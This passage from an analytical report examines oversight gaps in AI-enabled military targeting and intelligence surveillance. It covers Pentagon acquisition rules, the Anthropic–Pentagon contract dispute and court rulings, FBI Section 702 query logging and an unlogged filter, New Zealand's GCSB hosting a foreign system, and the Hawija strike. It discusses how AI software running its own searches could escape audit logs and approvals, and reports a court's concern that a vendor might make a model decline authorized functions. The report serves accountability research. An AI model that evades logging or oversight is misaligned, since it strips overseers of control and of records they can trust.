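Purchasing rules could have forced officials to address that question. The Pentagon's main channel for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, lets programs deliver in short cycles instead of fixing every requirement years ahead. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether the pathway's rules cover what a program office should do when the software is AI.

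They invented two programs and took each through the planning phase on paper. One is a targeting system, modeled partly on Maven, that fuses images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human. The other is an ordinary flight planner that finds fuel-efficient routes. For each program, they looked at data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, long-term upkeep, and human oversight. They then searched the governing documents for passages that required a specific entry in a plan, gave someone a task or set a point for a decision. They rated the guidance "explicit" where they found such a passage, "partial" where the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" where there was none.

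For the targeting system, only testing was rated "explicit", and that rating depended on supplementary guidance that a program office could overlook. The other four topics were rated "partial". On human oversight, the documents discuss accountability, intended use and the ability to control the system, but none of these is a required section of a plan, a standard criterion for a decision, or a review that a program must pass before it moves on. A program manager could apparently write that "a human makes the final decision" and proceed without anyone having to ask how long that person will have to decide or what they will see on the screen.

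Their finding on traceability may matter more to an investigator. The rules do not clearly require a record linking each released version to its training data, model weights and settings. Without one, Lugo and Davis warn, a team may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a compromised model or an ordinary software exploit. Traceability was much less of a problem for the flight planner, because its data come from established sources and normal version control is enough. That comparison is the best part of the study's design because it shows that the gaps are not just the usual vagueness of Pentagon rules.

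The ratings are still one analyst's judgment, with no second opinion to compare, and both programs are fictional. Lugo and Davis gathered the documents in November 2025, so the ratings do not reflect the June memorandum. The study covers what the rules require, not what program offices do, and a careful office may do much more. Its reach is also limited because the Pentagon increasingly buys AI through commercial licenses and large platform deals, including those with Palantir, which do not fit the pathway's model of a program that builds its own software.

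### Contract terms as a limit: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract may prohibit uses that policy and purchasing rules do not. Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the chief digital and AI office in July 2025. Its terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

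The limits were a weak control. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but the company could not read them. If someone had broken the terms, the military, which had agreed to follow them, would have held the evidence.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made similar wording mandatory for all AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its limits and kept two.

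Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The data broker market supports his argument. The Defense Intelligence Agency believes that it may buy Americans' location data without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would still allow software that works out where very large numbers of them sleep. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, treats the refusal as a supplier's warning that its product was unfit for a particular use. She finds the warning credible because contractors normally gain by overselling. But she also thinks companies are a structurally poor check on the military and should not have to serve as one.

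The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Military officers answer to civilian leaders and ultimately to voters, but company executives do not, so a company that limits a lawful operation takes part of the decision away from people who can be held accountable for it. That is a serious argument for democratic control, but a less convincing reason to punish a supplier, since the Pentagon had accepted the terms and could have bought elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

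On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might endanger government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. He made a formal finding of risk on March 3.

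The June memorandum then extended the Pentagon's position to the whole national security establishment. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must personally report it to the White House in writing. The public text does not require a similar personal report when an agency adopts a risky system.

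Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond before acting. The official justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three challenged actions. It relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, which the government had since dropped. Lin also noted that officials had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

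The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The case concerned the separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law, and the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considered authorized, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic could do this without a back door, because it trains each new version of Claude. The court was also judging whether the department's conclusion was reasonable, which is easier to show than that Anthropic would design Claude this way.

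The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, even though the parallel designation was ruled unlawful in California. Anthropic said that day that it was considering seeking further review.

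## Recording and auditing searches of collected communications

Officials decide in advance which tools an analyst may use, but only a record of each search can show whom she used them on. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data are the best-documented example, because past abuses led Congress to require that every such search be recorded and audited.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that from about 2016, department lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches found a rising number that broke the rules, often because agents misunderstood the legal standard. It also reports that in 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants a warrant rule, lists searches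 for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign in *FISA Section 702* (2026).

### The rules since April 2024

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which became law on April 20, 2024, wrote several of the FBI's own reforms into statute and added new ones. The rules on written reasons and approvals also appear in the procedures the court approves each year, so the lapse of Section 702 should not have ended them yet.

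The FBI gets raw data only from Section 702 targets relevant to its open, full national security investigations, which are about 3 percent of all targets. Suppose the FBI is investigating the armed group's fundraising in Ohio and therefore holds the "store" calls. An agent in Columbus wants to search them for the cousin's phone number.

An agent first has to select Section 702 data as a place to search. Until 2021 the system included it unless agents opted out, and many searched it by accident as a result. The agent then writes down the specific facts that make her think the search will return foreign intelligence. Finding it must also be her purpose, and the search must be narrow enough to avoid retrieving much else. The fact that a man has family abroad would not be enough, but an earlier call in which he asked a cousin to pay a supplier probably would be.

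Next she needs approval. The statute allows a supervisor or a lawyer to give it, but FBI leaders at first let only lawyers approve these searches. In 2025 they told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had decided not to change this for now. The agent can skip approval if the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. If the cousin were a politician or a journalist, the FBI's deputy director would have to approve the search. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the rules, but it had not studied the reasons.

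The system records the search term, the reason, the date and the agent's name. A team of seven FBI auditors checks these records weekly, and Justice Department lawyers must check each one within 180 days. If they find a violation, the department reports it to the court and Congress, and the agent loses access to raw surveillance data while the FBI reviews what happened. An agent who searched for information on a romantic partner would be referred for discipline. Repeated carelessness can lead to retraining or reassignment.

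The FBI used 57,094 search terms for Americans in 2023, about eight times as many as in 2025. The share of searches that returned any Section 702 data fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

### The participants filter

In August 2024, four months after the law passed, Justice Department lawyers reviewing an FBI field office found a feature that bypassed all of these steps. It had been part of one of the FBI's main surveillance databases since 2014.

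After running a search, an agent could pick an FBI case number or a target's account from a drop-down menu or type it into a search bar. The software then listed the people who had communicated with the target and, at least in the menu, how often each one appeared in the results. The agent could select a person and read that person's messages.

The agent in Columbus could have searched for the "store" number without needing a lawyer, because it belongs to a foreigner. The cousin's number would have appeared in the list, perhaps with his call count, 41, beside it, and selecting it would have brought up those calls. The software would not have required her to give a reason, and the log would have shown only a search for a foreign phone.

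The Justice Department concluded that the software did more than narrow existing results. When an agent selected a participant, it ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term. The FBI had not counted these as queries because it thought agents were only narrowing results they already had. That position was easier to defend in 2014, since Congress did not define a query or require records of searches for Americans until 2018.

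The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is the public record of the case. The court had raised the issue of the filter in a footnote in September 2024 and ordered the government to investigate. In February 2025 the department reported its conclusion to the court and had the FBI switch the filter off. The department told the court that it "does not presently have access to historical data", so it could not tell whether past searches had followed the rules, and nobody knows how often agents used the filter or on whom.

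The FBI rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a separate query, with the usual prompts and a log entry. It turned the filter back on later in 2025, after the department found that the new version complied. The court had already approved another year of surveillance in its March opinion.

Opinions differ on how much harm the filter did. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the privacy risk was probably minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already retrieved. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, likewise describes it as a menu for narrowing a search. The Justice Department estimated that if the first search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches probably met the legal standard too.

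The defenders are right that the filter gave agents almost nothing they could not already have read. But finding one American's calls among six months of a foreigner's could take hours, and with the filter it took seconds. The written statement is also supposed to justify singling out the cousin, and a good reason to look up the warehouse does not do that. The department found no sign that agents had used the filter improperly, but it was unlikely to find any without records of the filter's use.

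### A second opinion, still secret

The court found a similar problem in its March 2026 opinion, according to press reports. The Brennan Center, drawing on the *Times* and the *Washington Post*, says the FBI had been using another filter without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools.

If so, the official counts for 2025 are too low, as the center argues. The agencies may have had a better legal argument this time, perhaps that the new tools really did only sort results. Outsiders cannot judge this without the opinion.

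Members of Congress received a classified copy of the opinion in the spring. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee then wrote that they expected the government to publish it within 15 days (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*). The government missed that deadline in mid-May (Demand Progress, *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). It then missed the 180-day legal deadline, which it had met with two days to spare the year before. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The opinion was still secret in late November.

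### What the compliance rate measures

ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans follow the rules. The rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans and the Justice Department reviewed, and the sheet gives no dates for it. The sheet also lists 7,413 searches for 2025 (December 2024 through November 2025). Reviewers checked all of them, so the rate does not depend on a sample.

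At that rate, about 7,331 searches would be proper and 82 improper. These figures are approximate because the total of 7,413 counts distinct search terms, and an agent may use a term more than once.

Suppose agents also ran 2,000 searches for Americans through an unlogged filter that year, with no written reason and no approval, all in violation of the rules. The number of proper searches would still be 7,331, but the total would be 9,413, so the true compliance rate would be about 78 percent. The published rate would still be 98.9 percent. About 730 such searches, or 14 a week across the whole FBI, would be enough to bring the true rate below 90 percent.

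The 78 percent figure reflects broken procedures, and most of the 2,000 unlogged searches could still have been justified. In the first year after the reform, 99.3 percent of logged searches met the standard for purpose, facts and scope. If that rate held for the 7,413 logged searches, and 1,900 of the unlogged ones would also have met the standard, about 98.4 percent of all the searches were justified. The FBI could then fairly say that its agents behaved well, but it would have no records of the unlogged searches to prove it.

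Auditing every entry in a search log removes sampling error but cannot find searches that were never logged. The Oversight Board's staff put the FBI's compliance rate from April 2024 to April 2025 at 98.66 percent, but for about ten of those months the old filter was running without a log.

A logged search can also escape the full audit, because agents themselves mark whether a search term refers to an American. In a quarterly report to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in December 2024, the government counted 2,275 searches for Americans and 56 that staff had wrongly marked as not being for Americans. The court concluded that the FBI still needed to improve these records. The Justice Department also reviews samples of other searches, which can catch such mistakes.

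For a stronger check, auditors could take a sample of Americans' messages that agents had opened and look for the logged search that led to each one. The FBI can apparently count opened messages in some cases. After a coding error stopped one of its databases from deleting old material, the bureau found that staff had opened 130,514 items past their deletion date.

### The inspector general's findings and the FBI's defense

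The inspector general interviewed 26 people and reviewed the first year under the new law. By October 2025 the FBI had put all of the law's search reforms into practice, and the "widespread noncompliant querying" of earlier years appeared to be over. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. According to the court, only 31 of the 4,732 searches for Americans that Justice Department lawyers had audited by mid-March 2025 failed the legal standard.

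The FBI can therefore cite more than a good percentage in its defense. The number of searches fell sharply, lawyers now approve them in advance, and agents face consequences for violations. Government lawyers discovered the filter and reported it to the court, and the FBI switched it off about six months after the lawyers noticed it. Unlogged searches may have hidden some violations, but they can't explain why the logged searches had better reasons and fewer mistakes.

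The inspector general still declined to say the problem was over, because one good year was too little evidence given the FBI's record. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies throughout the period. Its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the FBI would fold the office into another division and abolish the post. The report also predates the court's 2026 opinion. If the press accounts are right, the FBI may have been running unlogged searches through a second filter while the inspectors were finishing their work.

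Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that agents now search too little and could miss a threat. The Oversight Board's staff heard that the long form, constant audits and fear of discipline may discourage agents from searching. Justice Department officials had also heard that some agents read raw data by hand instead of searching it, which the staff called potentially very inefficient. Reading by hand may also be worse for privacy, because an agent who reads everything sees more innocent people's messages and leaves no record of a search.

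### When software chooses what to retrieve

The legal definition of a query depends on search terms, which are usually keywords or identifiers such as phone numbers. The definition clearly applies when an agent types in a person's phone number. It is harder to apply when she uses a filter and only selects the person from a list, or when she uses machine learning and may not choose anyone at all.

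In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures to exclude "processing" from the definition of a query. Processing covers anything a machine does on its own to identify, label or organize data, as long as it does not show the data to a person or act on it without human involvement. The court approved the change, reasoning that a query is essentially an act of retrieval and that privacy suffers when a person or an algorithm inspects or uses the information. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst runs a search and chooses to use the tool.

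*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, traces these decisions. The government redacted most of the technical detail, but the note infers that the tools probably resemble search engines built on large language models. It proposes a "human observability" test, under which software would face closer legal scrutiny only if it could, on its own, make private information visible to a person.

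Under the court's approach, labeling is processing, so the classifier in the warehouse case could label calls as "deliveries" without a record or a reason. An analyst who opens the labeled calls is probably running a query, with the label as the search term. But "deliveries" does not identify an American, so the extra rules for US persons would not apply even if a third of the calls were the cousin's, and an auditor would see a lawful search for deliveries.

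The observability test would catch software that shows an analyst the cousin's calls without her asking. It works less well for ranking. If a model puts his calls at the top of 4,000 results, the analyst sees nothing she could not have reached by scrolling, and the same argument was used to defend the filter.

The court's 2025 opinion includes two other cases in which software made the record less clear. One NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data using phone numbers and accounts that the agency was tracking under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government said that suspending the automated part would significantly degrade the NSA's reporting. The court was not fully persuaded that the searches complied and asked whether the search terms could include Americans' identifiers. In the other case, automatic FBI alerts had marked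 messages in a way that could delay their deletion. The FBI could not work out how many messages it had kept too long because it could not tell the software's marks from people's.

AI software that writes its own searches would make the problem harder. Suppose the agent in Columbus asks the software who is paying for the trucks, and it runs 60 searches, three of them on the cousin's number. Those three would be queries for an American under the current definition. But the rules require "the person conducting the query" to have a specific factual basis for it beforehand, and she did not know the software would search his number.

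The FBI already has a rule for batch jobs, in which one user runs many search terms at once. Each term must meet the standard on its own, and a lawyer must approve the batch before it runs. The same rule could apply to AI agents. The software would list its proposed searches and wait for approval, which would make it much slower. Approving only the agent's original question would be faster, but the lawyer would not know if the agent went on to search for someone else, such as the subject's cousin.

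## Lending systems and data to another country's agency

American officials could switch off the FBI's filter and question the agents who had used it. Both are harder when the person using the data works for another government. Suppose an antenna in New Zealand had picked up the calls to "store", and a partner agency's equipment had passed them to the staff who nominated the warehouse as a target. New Zealand would have contributed to the strike, but another country would hold the record of the reasons for it.

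From 2013 to 2020, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), hosted a foreign partner's system that could help find targets. The GCSB agreed to host it without telling the responsible minister. *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability* (Horsley, 2024) traces the permissions from start to finish. Brendan Horsley wrote it as Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the independent official who oversees New Zealand's spy agencies. His public report does not call the system AI, and most technical details remain secret, but it gives an unusually full account of an authorization chain that crosses a border.

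GCSB intercepted signals, mostly for its own purposes. The partner's hardware, installed in a GCSB facility, selected some of them and sent them abroad, where the partner combined them with other information. Each use began with a tasking, an instruction to look for a particular signal, person or place. Horsley names neither the partner nor the system. RNZ (2024) reported that the journalist Nicky Hager believes the system was APPARITION, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that APPARITION was due to be installed at the base in June 2012.

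### From a 2008 signature to a 2012 agreement

The oldest permission dates from 2008, before anyone had proposed the system, when the minister authorized GCSB's director to give reports on foreign intelligence to a long list of agencies, including the partner. The authorization set no conditions on what GCSB could share, how, or for what purpose. Officials gave it to the minister to sign with no written advice on the risks. Horsley concluded that the word "reports" had to cover raw data likely to contain intelligence.

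Early on, GCSB staff prepared a presentation that described the system's military uses, raised legal and moral questions, and noted that GCSB would need a procedure for vetting taskings. They also put questions to the agency that ran the system and to another that already hosted it. The director-general, Sir Bruce Ferguson, reportedly had "no problem" with hosting it, and a senior officer signed an agreement in principle in late 2010.

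In 2011 the acting director-general, Simon Murdoch, wrote in an email that the minister might have to know about the system or consent to it. Murdoch left just before Christmas, and Ian Fletcher took over on February 3, 2012. In March a deputy director signed a memorandum of understanding with the partner. Fletcher told the inquiry that he did not recall anyone briefing him on it. Horsley found no record that anyone had told the minister.

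The staff member most worried about military use had told colleagues that the draft memorandum dealt with the problem, but nobody recorded how. GCSB also did not take up an offer to remove the function that supported military targeting. Horsley could not tell whether anyone had seriously considered the offer, because officials kept no notes of the meetings. He found no plot to hide the system from the minister. The one senior official on record as expecting to tell the minister had left before the memorandum was signed.

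### Consent by silence

Under the memorandum, the partner would email GCSB about a tasking, which went ahead unless GCSB replied with an objection. Yet the same document stated that foreign governments could operate from New Zealand only with its government's "full knowledge and concurrence".

NATO members adopt many decisions through consent by silence, which saves time among allies who trust each other. Such consent is genuine only if someone reads the notice, understands the purpose and has the authority to refuse. GCSB gave nobody that job, although the other agency that hosted the system had assigned staff to review, approve and carry out taskings. GCSB's operators had to ask the partner for a copy of the agreement GCSB had signed. One of them wrote that they had "no input whatsoever into the process".

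The other safeguards in the memorandum also failed in practice:

| Term of the memorandum | What Horsley found |
|---|---|
| GCSB could see the results of any tasking at any time | GCSB did not use the partner systems that gave access to results |
| GCSB could check every request for compliance | No record that staff questioned any request |
| The partner would not target New Zealand citizens or permanent residents | No record that GCSB checked for New Zealanders' data |
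| GCSB's data would be gone from the system within a year | No record that GCSB checked |
| Both sides would review the agreement after two years, then every three | Neither side ever did |

Horsley had to piece the taskings together from incomplete sources. The partner could supply records for only two years, and these showed eight taskings, seven of them requested by GCSB. A search of GCSB's email found 29 more requests to change which signals the system received. Monthly reports from 2013 and 2014 listed 22 taskings. He concluded that there were at least 45 in total, presumably because some entries in the monthly reports matched the emails. Only one tasking had a recorded purpose.

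Forty-five taskings in about seven years is roughly one every two months, so asking the partner for a sentence of explanation each time would have taken almost no effort. The real number of taskings was probably higher, since staff sometimes noticed large amounts of data leaving the system when no request was on file, and they noticed only because the traffic caused technical problems. The partner did not need to request a change if it could use signals that GCSB was already sending. GCSB told Horsley that in such cases it would know that the partner could use the data, but not whether it had.

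The same arrangement would suit a partner whose software generates its own taskings. Even 60 taskings a day would all go ahead unless the host objected, and the host might not notice that anything had changed.

### Lawful but improper

Horsley found that GCSB had acted lawfully in hosting the system without asking the minister, because the 2008 authorization was broad enough to cover it. But he found that it had acted improperly, because the law placed the agency under the minister's control, and a minister cannot control an arrangement that officials have not disclosed. Cabinet guidance also told officials to inform ministers promptly of significant matters, under the "no surprises" principle. Horsley thought the arrangement was plainly significant, since the partner could operate the equipment remotely and GCSB knew that a prime use of the system's data had been to support military action.

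Later permissions had the same weakness. Ministers signed new authorizations for sharing intelligence, and from 2018 GCSB collected the relevant signals under warrants, but none of the applications mentioned the system. An equipment failure stopped it in 2020. GCSB's senior leaders and lawyers first learned of it after that, following concerns about a different partner system. They told Horsley about the stopped system and kept it switched off.

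GCSB then concluded that a warrant issued in 2020 had covered the system, even though the applicants did not know the system existed. Horsley largely accepted this. The warrant authorized GCSB to collect signals, a separate ministerial authorization covered sharing them, and both were broad. He even found that GCSB had met its duty of candour, which requires an applicant to disclose all material facts, because the facts that mattered to the warrant concerned collection.

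That reasoning is sound as far as the warrant goes, but the result is odd. An auditor would find that the warrant and the sharing authorization were both valid and properly signed, but neither would show that a foreign agency had equipment in the building. The signatures legally tie the minister to the activity, but the minister never had a chance to refuse it.

Horsley identified two places where broad wording was not enough. From 2017 GCSB had to follow a human rights policy before sharing intelligence. Because the partner was on an approved list, GCSB had to review an individual case only if it had specific and reliable information that the partner might use the intelligence in a way that breached human rights. GCSB had never asked what the taskings were for, so it was unlikely to have such information. Horsley found that operating the system this way did not fully comply with the minister's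 authorization.

The other concerned new collection. If GCSB had redirected its antennas at the partner's request to support a military operation, it would have acted outside every authorization and therefore unlawfully. The records did not show whether this had happened, and Horsley wrote that he had "no comfort" that it had not. He considered military use of GCSB's data less likely than use of data from other sources, because GCSB's collection covered a limited area, but he could not rule it out.

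He recommended that GCSB write guidance on taking significant foreign agreements to the minister, list all foreign-operated systems in the country, audit its systems, review agreements on a schedule, and let his office see new agreements. These changes would make it much harder for GCSB to forget a system. None of them would require GCSB to respond to each tasking, so even a properly registered system could still operate without its response.

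In its reply, GCSB accepted all five recommendations and admitted failings, "particularly not informing the Minister responsible of the day". Director-General Andrew Clark called the agency "a very different organisation today". A joint policy supports his claim. Since 2021 it has required every foreign arrangement to have a named owner and an entry in a central register, and the minister must approve any that involve new policy. Horsley agreed that a repeat was less likely, but warned that the agency would still be vulnerable when its director changed.

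### Hawija: Dutch bombs and American intelligence

On the night of June 2, 2015, the Netherlands relied on an ally's information when its F-16s bombed a site in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State was building vehicle bombs. A large store of explosives inside blew up and destroyed buildings far beyond the target, killing at least 70 civilians. The public learned only in 2019 that the planes were Dutch.

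The Dutch approved the Hawija strike after a US assessment that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The government later told a court that the estimate showed only a small risk of damage to one neighboring building. Such an estimate could not account for explosives that were missing from its inputs.

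A government-appointed commission under Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 and reopened its inquiry that year. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) restated its main finding, that the intelligence services had missed the explosives. It also found that both the Dutch and the American military should have known that people, including some displaced by the war, lived in the industrial area around the target. The American commander knew that the intelligence was limited and that homes were nearby, but went ahead with the strike because vehicle bombs often killed many civilians, a decision the commission called a conscious risk.

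It used the same words about the Netherlands. The Dutch team at the coalition's air command center in Qatar had neither an officer from Dutch military intelligence nor a legal adviser, although the Americans had told the Dutch what staffing they wanted. The team took one precaution by moving the strike from 9 p.m. to midnight, but nobody there was responsible for judging whether the intelligence was good enough. The CIA had agreed with the choice of target while noting the potential for collateral damage, according to US Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*. A Dutch intelligence officer in Qatar could at least have asked whether any agency had reservations.

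The commission also ran into problems with the Dutch ministry's own records. For years it asked for video that a Dutch F-16 had taken the morning after the strike, and the ministry replied that someone had recorded over it. In March 2025, two months after the commission reported, the ministry found the video at an air base in Leeuwarden. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the defence minister told parliament that a second commission had found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the video. The minister apologized again for the harm but maintained that the strike was lawful.

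Survivors and relatives are suing the Dutch state over the Hawija strike. Their lawyers argue that anyone bombing a bomb factory could have expected a large second explosion. The state answered that it could not produce the targeting file or the damage estimates from earlier strikes, because the United States holds most of that material and classifies it. After a hearing in October 2023, the court ruled provisionally that a state claiming it acted lawfully must provide information to support that claim, according to *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* by PAX, a Dutch peace organization that has investigated the strike. Other judges were to decide whether the secrecy was justified, so the final judgment could still rest on incomplete evidence. The case was pending in July 2026, according to a Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) memo.

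The commission could not impose liability, but its finding describes a practical duty for a country that takes part in strikes to have its own people present who can test an ally's intelligence. The court's preliminary view would reinforce that duty, since a state that never obtained the file might be unable to defend itself in court.

### Two courts on supplying the means

Noor Khan asked the English courts to examine the supplier's role in a drone strike. On March 17, 2011, a missile from a drone killed his father, who was presiding over an outdoor meeting of elders in Datta Khel, in northwest Pakistan, to settle a commercial dispute. Khan said the strike also killed 49 others and that the CIA had operated the drone.

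Khan's case against Britain rested on press reports, chiefly a 2010 *Sunday Times* report that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, used phone intercepts to give the Americans the locations of militants. The government would neither confirm nor deny it. British warrants govern how GCHQ obtains such intercepts, but Khan's complaint was about sharing the resulting intelligence.

He asked the court to declare that a GCHQ officer could be committing a crime under English law by passing on a person's location while foreseeing a serious risk that the CIA would use it to kill that person. He also wanted the foreign secretary to publish a policy on when officers could lawfully share such information. His lawyers argued that the court could decide the case by looking only at the British officers' conduct.

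The High Court rejected Khan's claim in *Khan v SSFCA* (2012). Lord Justice Moses explained that English courts generally do not judge the official acts of foreign states, partly because other governments treat a court's judgment as its country's position. The Court of Appeal also dismissed the claim in January 2014, holding that however Khan presented it, it involved "serious criticisms of the acts of a foreign state" (quoted by the American Society of International Law).

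There are exceptions for clear breaches of international law and grave violations of human rights. The court found that none applied, but Just Security's *Noor Khan* criticizes it for hardly discussing them. The commentary adds that Khan does not seem to have relied on an exception, since that would have meant openly accusing the United States. His request for a published policy looks the easiest to grant, because a minister can set conditions for sharing without anyone ruling on a particular strike. But his lawyers based it on the risk of helping to commit war crimes, so it failed with the rest.

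The English courts therefore never decided whether Britain had a duty to know how its ally would use a location. The facts were clearer in Germany, where the US air base at Ramstein has a satellite relay station that carries signals for armed drones. In 2010 and 2011 the Americans told the German defence ministry about the station and said they would use it to control armed drones abroad. The Germans raised no objection. In August 2012 a drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed relatives of several Yemenis, who sued Germany two years later.

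In 2019 an appeals court in Münster partly agreed with the Yemeni plaintiffs. It ordered the German government to take suitable measures to satisfy itself that American use of Ramstein for armed drones in Yemen complied with international law. The order came close to imposing a duty to find out whether it did. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint on July 15, 2025.

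The constitutional ruling still went further than the English one. According to *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026), the court reasoned that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even abroad. This mandate can become a specific duty to protect the lives of foreigners in a foreign country from a third state, but only if German authorities have made a specific contribution of some weight and there is a serious danger that the third state is systematically breaking rules that protect life. A serious danger requires strong indications that give real reason to fear violations, not just a possibility of them.

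The complaint failed because the judges did not find such systematic violations, according to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*. A court assessing the danger must also give great weight to the German government's own legal view, as long as that view is defensible. This deference is arguably reasonable, since governments conduct foreign policy and the law on drone strikes outside recognized battlefields is disputed. But the government is also the defendant, and the base matters to its most important alliance. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) argues that the court missed a chance to strengthen the new duty by letting judges fully review the government's view.

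Under the German test, a state must act once it has strong evidence of a pattern, but it has no general obligation to collect that evidence. GCSB's human rights policy also did not require the agency to ask what a tasking was for. In both countries, the partner holds most of the evidence that would trigger the duty. The Münster order would have required the German government to ask for it.

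## Approving a target that software has proposed

GCSB's staff did not know why their partner wanted a signal. The American officer who approves the warehouse strike is better placed, because she can open the target folder and send it back if she has doubts. What she learns from the folder depends on which checks her commander kept and which software helped fill it.

### From nomination to approval

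Any command, service or agency may propose the warehouse as a target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), reviewers independent of the proposer check whether the target folder is complete enough and return it with comments if it is not.

If the commander wants vetting, the folder goes to the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They normally have 10 working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command justifies the urgency. One request should cover about 20 targets. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and it votes only on its own kind of intelligence. For example, the NSA could agree that the man on the phone runs a warehouse where trucks bring rocket parts, and the geospatial agency could agree that the building in the satellite image is a warehouse. The Defense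 Intelligence Agency, which combines sources, is the agency most likely to ask whether the two warehouses are the same building.

Commanders may skip vetting a target. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against skipping it because that could significantly increase the commander's risk, but by 2018 they were calling vetting optional.

Someone must validate the proposed target by deciding whether it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander holds this power and may delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the director of operations. A military lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful and what limits to put on it, but does not make the decision.

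Staff validate a target once for planning and again for attack. At the planning stage, the Joint Chiefs tell them to keep a target even if striking it would probably harm civilians, because conditions change. Staff can put such a target on the restricted list. The first legal opinion on the warehouse may therefore come before anyone has estimated how many people a strike would kill.

Trained staff estimate the expected harm when planners choose a weapon. The commander must not base the decision on that estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the region, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. The estimate can include only the people and hazards the staff know about. At Hawija, the planners knew the site made vehicle bombs but badly underestimated how much explosive was inside.

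Finally, the commander or a delegate approves the whole ranked list at once, so one signature can cover many buildings.

Each command also sets an expiry date for intelligence on a target. Once the date passes, the target should come off the list until staff vet and validate it again. This rule might not have caught the five-year-old record in the warehouse case, because the rule concerns what a target is used for. Recent calls about rocket parts would keep the intelligence on the warehouse's function current, even if nobody had checked since 2021 whether a family lived upstairs.

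Staff must record the agencies' votes, the validation result and any restrictions, including who imposed each one and who may lift it. The Joint Chiefs wrote these rules before Maven existed, and the entries have no obvious place to record the software that proposed the target or the score it gave.

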